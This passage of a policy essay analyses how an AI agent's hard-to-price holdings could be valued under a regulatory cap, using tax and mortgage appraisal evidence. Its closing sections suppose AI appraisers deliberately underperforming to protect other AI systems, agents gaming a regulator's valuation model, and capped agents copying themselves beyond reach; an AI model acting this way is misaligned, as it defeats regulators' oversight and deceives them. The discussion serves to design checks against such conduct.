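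The panel isn't perfectly blind either. Its members see the taxpayer's figure, which may pull their own towards it and make the taxpayer's bias look smaller than it is. They also see research from the IRS staff who handle the cases, and those staff could select comparable sales that favour the tax authority.

Later reports can't settle the matter because they have combined all types of tax since 2015. In 2022, the panel raised 63 values and lowered 71, cutting the total by 56%, according to the IRS's *Annual Summary Report for Fiscal Year 2022* (2023). Either inflated donations or a few very expensive works could explain that cut. The panel cut the total by only 2% the next year.

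If the panel's figures were right, the estate and gift appraisals totalled 17% less than the true value in 2004, 26% less in 2008 and 18% less in 2014. Undervaluation of that size would let an agent with $6.0 million to $6.75 million of holdings appear to comply with a $5 million cap. The error is in the same direction as in the earlier cases where a low figure saved money, including Facebook's valuation of the rights it passed to its Irish subsidiary and the prices Taiwan's landowners declared.

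### What changes when the holder is an AI agent

None of these studies involves an AI agent, and an agent's valuations could lean further for several reasons. The first is that a low valuation can bring a larger reward. In the three years in the table, the top rate of federal estate tax was between 40% and 48%, so heirs saved less than half a dollar for each dollar off a valuation. They also risked paying more tax on a later sale, because a lower starting value increases the taxable gain. When a cap is tightly binding, each dollar off a valuation frees a whole dollar of room under the cap and creates no later tax bill.

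An agent can also produce valuations very cheaply. Suppose honest valuations of a dataset have errors that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20%. An operator who pays for three independent valuations and submits the lowest will submit a figure that is 17% too low on average. With a hundred independent valuations, the lowest will be about 50% too low on average. The submitted figure is biased even though every valuation is honest, because the operator chooses the lowest. A hundred runs of one model would share many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could still be large if the agent varied the assumptions each time.

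Software doesn't earn fees or rely on brokers for work, so a model that values a dataset without knowing the cap or who owns the data might lean less towards the party being valued than a human appraiser who wants repeat business. But an operator could train or instruct the model to favour low figures, and the studies of homes and bonds can't show how often operators would do so.

Homes, bonds and paintings are sold, so a later sale may show that an appraiser valued them too low. But nobody will ever sell the example agent's administrator credential, so a wrong value for it could go uncorrected for as long as the agent holds it.

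### From $2 million to $16 million

How far an operator can skew a valuation depends on how much discretion the methods allow. The next table gives separate totals for the lowest and highest seriously defensible figures. For the newsletter, it leaves out the mailing-list price of 50 cents a name.

| Holding | Lowest | Reason | Highest | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1.0 million | Face value | $1.0 million | Face value |
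| Reserved compute | $0 | The agent still has to pay for each hour | $7.0 million | Full rental price of the capacity |
| Proprietary data | $0.2 million | Cost of rebuilding with current AI tools | $6.0 million | Price of an exclusive licence |
| Insider access | $0 | Nobody can buy it | No figure | No method gives a reliable price |
| Social influence | $0.8 million | Cost of attracting new subscribers | $2.0 million | Sale of a similar newsletter |
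| Total | $2.0 million | | $16.0 million, plus the credential | |

Depending on the valuation, the same five holdings on the same day put the agent either $3.0 million under its $5 million cap or at least $11.0 million over it. The highest total is eight times the lowest, a far wider range than the leans in the art appraisals.

The better-supported figures from earlier total about $9.0 million: $1.0 million in cash, $3.5 million for the saving on compute, $2.5 million for the dataset's expected income and $2.0 million for the newsletter. An operator would have to cut that total by 44% to comply. Undervaluation as large as that in the estate and gift appraisals would reduce it only to between $6.7 million and $7.5 million. The operator would therefore have to undervalue by more than those taxpayers did, and the low column shows that it could do so without making up any figures.

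Half of the $14.0 million gap comes from the compute, where the dispute is mostly about what the cap should measure. If the rules required every appraiser to count the saving at $3.5 million, the totals would run from $5.5 million to $12.5 million, and even the lowest would put the agent over its cap. But if the saving were only $1.75 million, as it would be compared with a new reservation at $3 an hour, the lowest total would fall to $3.75 million and the agent could again be within its cap.

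## Whether outside checks can correct the lean

Appraisers can value the example agent's holdings at $2.0 million or at $16.0 million without breaking the rules of their methods. Defenders of appraisal say this range need not favour the operator if outsiders choose the appraiser, penalise low valuations or correct them later. Mortgage lenders and tax authorities have tried several of these remedies. A remedy for AI agents must also work when the operator knows far more about the holdings than anyone checking them.

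### Keeping the client away from the appraiser

The lender Washington Mutual allegedly pressed an appraisal firm for high house valuations before the 2008 financial crisis. The resulting legal case led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009 and covered loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most American mortgages. The Code required lenders to keep their loan sales staff separate from the people who dealt with appraisers, and it barred anyone with an interest in the loan from trying to influence the valuation.

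*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) compared appraisals in the six months before and after the change. It used more expensive homes as a comparison group because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can't buy very large loans.

| Appraisal compared with the agreed price | Covered homes, before | Covered homes, after | Expensive homes, before | Expensive homes, after |
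|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below it | 11.0% | 15.2% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Exactly equal | 34.7% | 36.1% | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Up to 5% above | 40.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| More than 5% above | 13.6% | 9.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% |

Most of the change occurred in both groups, so the housing crash probably caused much of it. After adjusting for differences between lenders and places, Ding and Nakamura estimate that the Code raised the share of low appraisals by 2.1 percentage points. That may be an underestimate, because many buyers of expensive homes took out loans small enough for the Code to cover. Even so, about 85% of appraisals on covered homes were at or above the agreed price.

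A lower appraisal isn't necessarily more accurate. The rate at which lenders refused loans because the home wasn't worth enough fell for both kinds of loan, but it fell less for covered loans. Ding and Nakamura estimate that the Code left the rate for covered loans 1.2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Some appraisers may have become more cautious during the crash. Many lenders also began hiring appraisers through management companies, which usually paid them less and sometimes sent people who didn't know the area.

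Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao (2020), in *Can regulation de-bias appraisers?*, studied refinancing, in which an owner replaces a mortgage without selling the property. They found that the Code reduced inflated valuations by 16% among large lenders, compared with small lenders and a placebo sample. The effect was strongest in markets with few sales and little financial distress. This is mildly encouraging for a cap, since the holdings that are hardest to value under it also trade rarely, but a 16% reduction leaves most of the inflation in place.

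Hiding the figure that the client wants may work better than separating the client from the appraiser. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, examined nine million refinancing appraisals from 2013 to 2017. The owner or loan officer had estimated the home's value on the application, and the rules forbade anyone to tell the appraiser. About 7% of appraisals matched the estimate exactly, compared with the 36% that matched the agreed price in Ding and Nakamura's data, where appraisers normally knew it. The two groups of loans differ in other ways, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole difference. The estimate also wasn't always kept secret, since coincidence and rounding don't explain the 7%, and the matches were concentrated among certain appraisers.

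Whoever appraises a resource for a cap therefore shouldn't know the limit, the agent's other holdings or how much more the agent can hold. The operator also shouldn't be able to reject one appraisal and order another, as homeowners sometimes can when they refinance.

None of this gives the appraiser better information. A house appraiser can walk through the rooms and look up sales on the same street, but an appraiser of the agent's dataset needs the operator's revenue forecast, its customer list and its account of how hard the data would be to replace. If the forecast is misleading, the valuation will be too, even if the appraiser is independent and honest.

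### Fines for gross undervaluation

A penalty gives the operator a reason to correct the forecast itself. The US Code's *Accuracy-Related and Fraud Penalties* (2021) sets penalties for undervaluing property in estates and gifts when the undervaluation leads to more than $5,000 of unpaid tax.

| Claimed value as a share of the correct value | Penalty for the undervaluation |
|---|---|
| More than 65% | None |
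| More than 40%, up to 65% | 20% of the unpaid tax |
| 40% or less | 40% of the unpaid tax |

Fraud carries a 75% penalty at any level. US Code's *Substantial and gross valuation misstatements attributable to incorrect appraisals* adds a penalty for the appraiser, based on 10% of the unpaid tax, up to a cap.

The thresholds protect people from fines for honest disagreement, but they leave considerable room for bias. An heir can value a $1 million painting at $660,000 without reaching the first threshold. Art appraisals in audited estate and gift returns were 17% to 26% too low in total, and an heir whose figure was low by that much would owe the missing tax but no undervaluation penalty. Under the same 65% threshold, an agent with almost $7.7 million of holdings could report $5 million and avoid a fine.

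Above the thresholds, the penalties are weak unless detection is likely. Suppose an heir avoids tax T, and with probability d the tax authority finds out and collects T plus a penalty at rate π. The expected gain is:

T − d(1 + π)T

The expected gain from undervaluing is positive whenever d, the chance of detection, is below 1/(1 + π), where π is the penalty rate. With a 20% penalty, undervaluing pays unless the chance of detection exceeds 83%. That threshold falls to 71% with a 40% penalty and 57% with the 75% fraud penalty. The calculation omits interest, legal fees and the heir's conscience, which all make undervaluing less attractive. A regulator could set much higher fines for breaking a cap, but a very high fine for an honest mistake would deter operators from holding anything that is hard to value.

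The larger difficulty is that a fine for undervaluation requires a correct value to compare against. Nobody can establish one for the administrator credential, and the operator could defend a low figure for the dataset by showing that it followed a recognised method. US law also waives these penalties if a taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Fines can therefore deter figures that no method supports, but they have little effect on an operator who picks the lowest of several defensible ones.

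Penalties for withholding evidence avoid that difficulty, because a regulator can prove that a document existed without knowing what the dataset is worth. US rules on prices between related companies already let a company escape one type of penalty if it used a reasonable method, had the supporting documents when it filed its return, and hands them over within 30 days of a request. A cap could require an operator to file every valuation it commissions. An operator that commissioned a hundred and filed only the lowest would be hiding the other ninety-nine, which is much easier to prove than bias.

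### Making an arbiter choose one side's figure

When two sides expect a judge to split the difference, both have a reason to exaggerate. The US Tax Court recognised this in the Facebook case when it repeated a 1980 warning that it might adopt one side's figure outright instead of the "middle-of-the-road compromise" both sides seem to expect. But the court built its own figure of about $7.786 billion, using inputs from both sides.

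In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one figure, and the arbiter must choose one of the two as the binding result. Major League Baseball uses it to settle players' salaries. An unreasonable figure is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to be moderate.

Under this rule, an arbiter who thought $7.786 billion was right would have had to accept Facebook's $6.3 billion over the IRS's $19.945 billion. The IRS could have won with any figure from just above $6.3 billion to about $9.27 billion. Both sides would presumably have submitted different figures if they had known the rule.

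The moderation has limits, because each side weighs a better figure against a smaller chance of winning. Suppose both sides think the arbiter's estimate of the dataset's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the arbiter picks the closer figure. If each side cares only about the average result, their best figures are equally far from μ, and the gap between them is:

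√(2π) × σ, or about 2.5σ

Here π is the constant 3.14, not the penalty rate. With a mean of $2.5 million and a standard deviation of $0.8 million, the operator submits $1.5 million and the regulator $3.5 million, and each wins half the time. If the arbiter's estimate is twice as uncertain, they submit $0.5 million and $4.5 million. The method therefore produces the most extreme figures in thin markets, where the evidence is poorest.

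Final-offer arbitration also fails to draw out private information. If only the operator knows that the dataset is worth $5 million, the arbiter's estimate will still centre on $2.5 million, and the operator has no reason to submit more than $1.5 million. The process pulls both sides towards the arbiter's estimate, whether or not it is right. It suits reserved compute best, because both sides can look up the rental rate and only a few adjustments remain in dispute.

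### Using later income to correct the forecast

An operator can misstate a forecast more easily than it can hide several years of income. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a tax rule based on this. It applies when a company transfers an asset such as a patent to a related company, no reliable comparable exists, and the asset's future income is highly uncertain. Its *Guidance for Tax Administrations* (2018) explains that a tax authority may otherwise have to rely entirely on what the taxpayer tells it, and lets the authority use later results to check the original forecast.

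In its main example, a company sells an affiliate the patent on a partly tested drug for 700, expecting sales to begin in the sixth year, but they begin in the third. The tax authority may treat the early sales as evidence that the forecast was too low. The company must then show either that it had allowed for the possibility or that nobody could have foreseen it. If it can't, the authority recalculates the original price. If the revised price is 1,000, the authority can tax another 300 of profit, but if it is 800, the authority can't use this rule because the change is within a 20% margin.

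The authority has to consider how likely the actual income looked at the time, and may not simply substitute it for the forecast. Suppose the example agent's operator forecast that the dataset would bring in $4 million a year in revenue, and the agent earned $10 million. With an 8% royalty and the Tax Court's discount rate of 17.7%, using the actual revenue raises the value from about $1.0 million to $2.5 million. But if $4 million and $10 million had seemed equally likely, the fair original value was about $1.8 million.

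That distinction matters when a regulator decides whether to fine the operator for its old forecast, but much less when the regulator decides what the agent may hold from now on, because a cap limits present holdings. If the dataset has proved to be worth $2.5 million, the regulator can count it at that value even if nobody could have predicted it.

Of the remedies so far, correction by results works best against an operator that knows more than its appraiser, because the missing information eventually appears in the accounts. But the operator partly controls what appears there. It can leave a dataset idle until after a review, or have the agent use the data for its own purposes instead of selling anything. The credential may never bring in any income of its own. A 20% margin would also be generous for a cap, since an agent reporting $5 million could hold $6 million without facing a correction.

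Later evidence can also mislead. In the Facebook case, the company cited its failed attempts at a mobile app as proof that the risks in 2010 had been real. The IRS answered that these were minor setbacks for a company that became one of the world's most valuable. The Tax Court allowed both sides to use such evidence but gave less weight to more distant events.

### When the correction comes too late

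The Facebook dispute also shows how slow an accurate correction can be. The two sides started almost $13.7 billion apart. After the court settled the main inputs, their figures were $7.79 billion and $8.24 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025). The court had removed about 97% of the gap, but by then the case was 15 years old.

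A tax authority can tolerate that delay because the company can pay the missing tax with interest, which leaves the government with roughly the money it should have had. If a cap exists only to stop agents from gradually accumulating too much wealth, a late correction may also be tolerable, since the agent can sell the excess.

A cap meant to prevent an irreversible act is different. An agent with too much compute might copy itself to machines that nobody can trace, and one with too much access might destroy a client's records. Revaluing its holdings afterwards undoes neither. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent over its cap has a 5% chance each year of doing something irreversible. The chance that it does so before a correction after n years is:

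1 − 0.95ⁿ

If the correction takes four years, as in the OECD's first example, the chance is 19%. If it takes fifteen, the chance is 54%.

The prospect of a later correction could still deter the operator. A large company with a reputation and assets to lose may well behave better if it expects an audit in four years. An operator that can close and reopen under another name has less to fear, and an agent that needs to exceed the cap for only a week has no reason to care about an audit in the fourth year. Such agents have to be checked before they acquire or use the holding.

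### Counting the highest plausible value

A regulator can decide in advance to count each holding at the highest value the evidence supports, unless the operator proves it is worth less. The operator then gains nothing by withholding information from the appraiser. If its records show that a dataset earns little, for example, it has good reason to produce them.

Tax disputes already place much of the burden of proof on the party with the records. Facebook had to prove its case against the IRS's original tax claim, while the IRS had to prove the increase it asked for later. The Tax Court said who bore the burden made no difference, because it had enough evidence to decide every issue. Under a cap, evidence will often be missing, and the burden of proof will then decide the result.

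This example counts the agent's cash, dataset and reserved compute, but not its newsletter or credential. The highest plausible value for the dataset is $6.0 million, the price of an exclusive licence, but we assume its true value is $2.5 million. The reserved compute saves $17,520 a year per GPU.

| What the operator can prove about the dataset | Amount counted | Room left after $1.0 million of cash | GPUs the agent can keep |
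|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.0 million | None, $2.0 million over | 0, and it can't keep the dataset |
| It is worth at most $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | 57 |
| It is worth $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | 85 |

Without proof, the agent must give up a dataset that it could safely have kept. In the earlier example, losing the dataset cut the agent's profit by $0.9 million a year if nothing could replace it. If the operator can prove a limit of $3.0 million but not the exact value, it keeps the dataset and loses the use of 28 GPUs. These losses fall most heavily on operators with honest but poor records, and on small ones that can't afford experts.

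Raising the cap would restore some of the lost activity, but it would benefit the wrong agents. If the rule doubles the counted value of hard-to-price holdings on average, a regulator might raise the cap from $5 million to $10 million to compensate. An agent with only cash could then hold twice as much as before, even though the rule never raised the counted value of cash. A better way to limit the lost activity is to let the operator keep the holding under supervision while the operator gathers proof, for example by allowing the agent to query a dataset but not copy it.

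The rule doesn't remove all of the operator's advantage. The operator can still show the regulator only the evidence that supports a low value, or arrange a cheap licence with a friendly firm and offer that as proof. Fines for withholding documents would help with the first problem. The rule also needs an upper figure to start from. The credential has none, so applying the rule to it amounts to a ban unless the regulator uses a separate limit on possible loss.

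A duty to sell at the declared price also puts pressure on the holder, but only if someone is willing to buy. The highest-value rule requires only a regulator prepared to refuse permission, so it can work for a dataset that nobody else knows about.

### AI as appraiser and as appraised party

Human appraisers would struggle to value the holdings of thousands of agents every month, so a regulator will be tempted to use AI. A model doesn't depend on the operator for repeat business, and the regulator can give it only the necessary evidence and erase its memory afterwards.

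House valuation gives some idea of how trading bias for random error might work out. Statistical programs that estimate house prices aren't subject to pressure from clients, but they work without an inspection of the interior. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that the programs' random errors hurt predictions of which refinanced loans would default about as much as the appraisers' bias did, so neither source was much better. They cite earlier research on purchase loans, where bias is stronger, which found that the programs did better at critical loan sizes. However, these programs rely on records of many sales, and nobody has a comparable record for private datasets or newsletters.

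Language models can handle more varied evidence, but they tend to rate their own text more highly. That could matter if the appraised agent and the appraiser run on the same model. The agent would argue for a low value, and even if a human expert made a better case for a high one, the appraiser might favour the agent's case because it resembles its own writing. A regulator would have to test whether the effect is large enough to change a valuation. Using models from different developers would probably reduce the risk, though models trained on similar text may share some preferences.

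A model might also do the work badly on purpose, perhaps because it objects to a valuation that would force another AI system to give up resources. The regulator can't assume the model would disclose its objection, and the poor work would be very hard to spot. In a thin market, an appraiser that reports finding no comparable sales could plausibly have searched carefully or hardly at all. Suppose a model that tries finds a usable sale in 50% of cases, and one that holds back finds one in 40%. A regulator would need roughly 390 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

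A regulator can test for the lean directly by asking a model to value the same dataset many times, varying the purpose (a sale, an insurance claim or a cap) and whether the owner is a person or an AI agent. The evidence would stay the same, so any consistent difference would be a lean. The study of foreclosed homes with two appraisals used this design, and software makes it easy to repeat. A model that can distinguish tests from real valuations could still pass, so the regulator should build the tests from real cases and mix them in with ordinary work.

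The operator's information advantage grows when the party being valued is an AI. A capable agent could obtain the regulator's model, run it privately and rewrite its evidence repeatedly until the model returned a low figure, possibly without making a false statement. Keeping the choice of model secret would make this harder, as would collecting evidence directly from cloud providers, customers and banks instead of from the agent. Those records can show how much compute the agent used and what its dataset earned, but not what it could do with access it has never used, such as a password.
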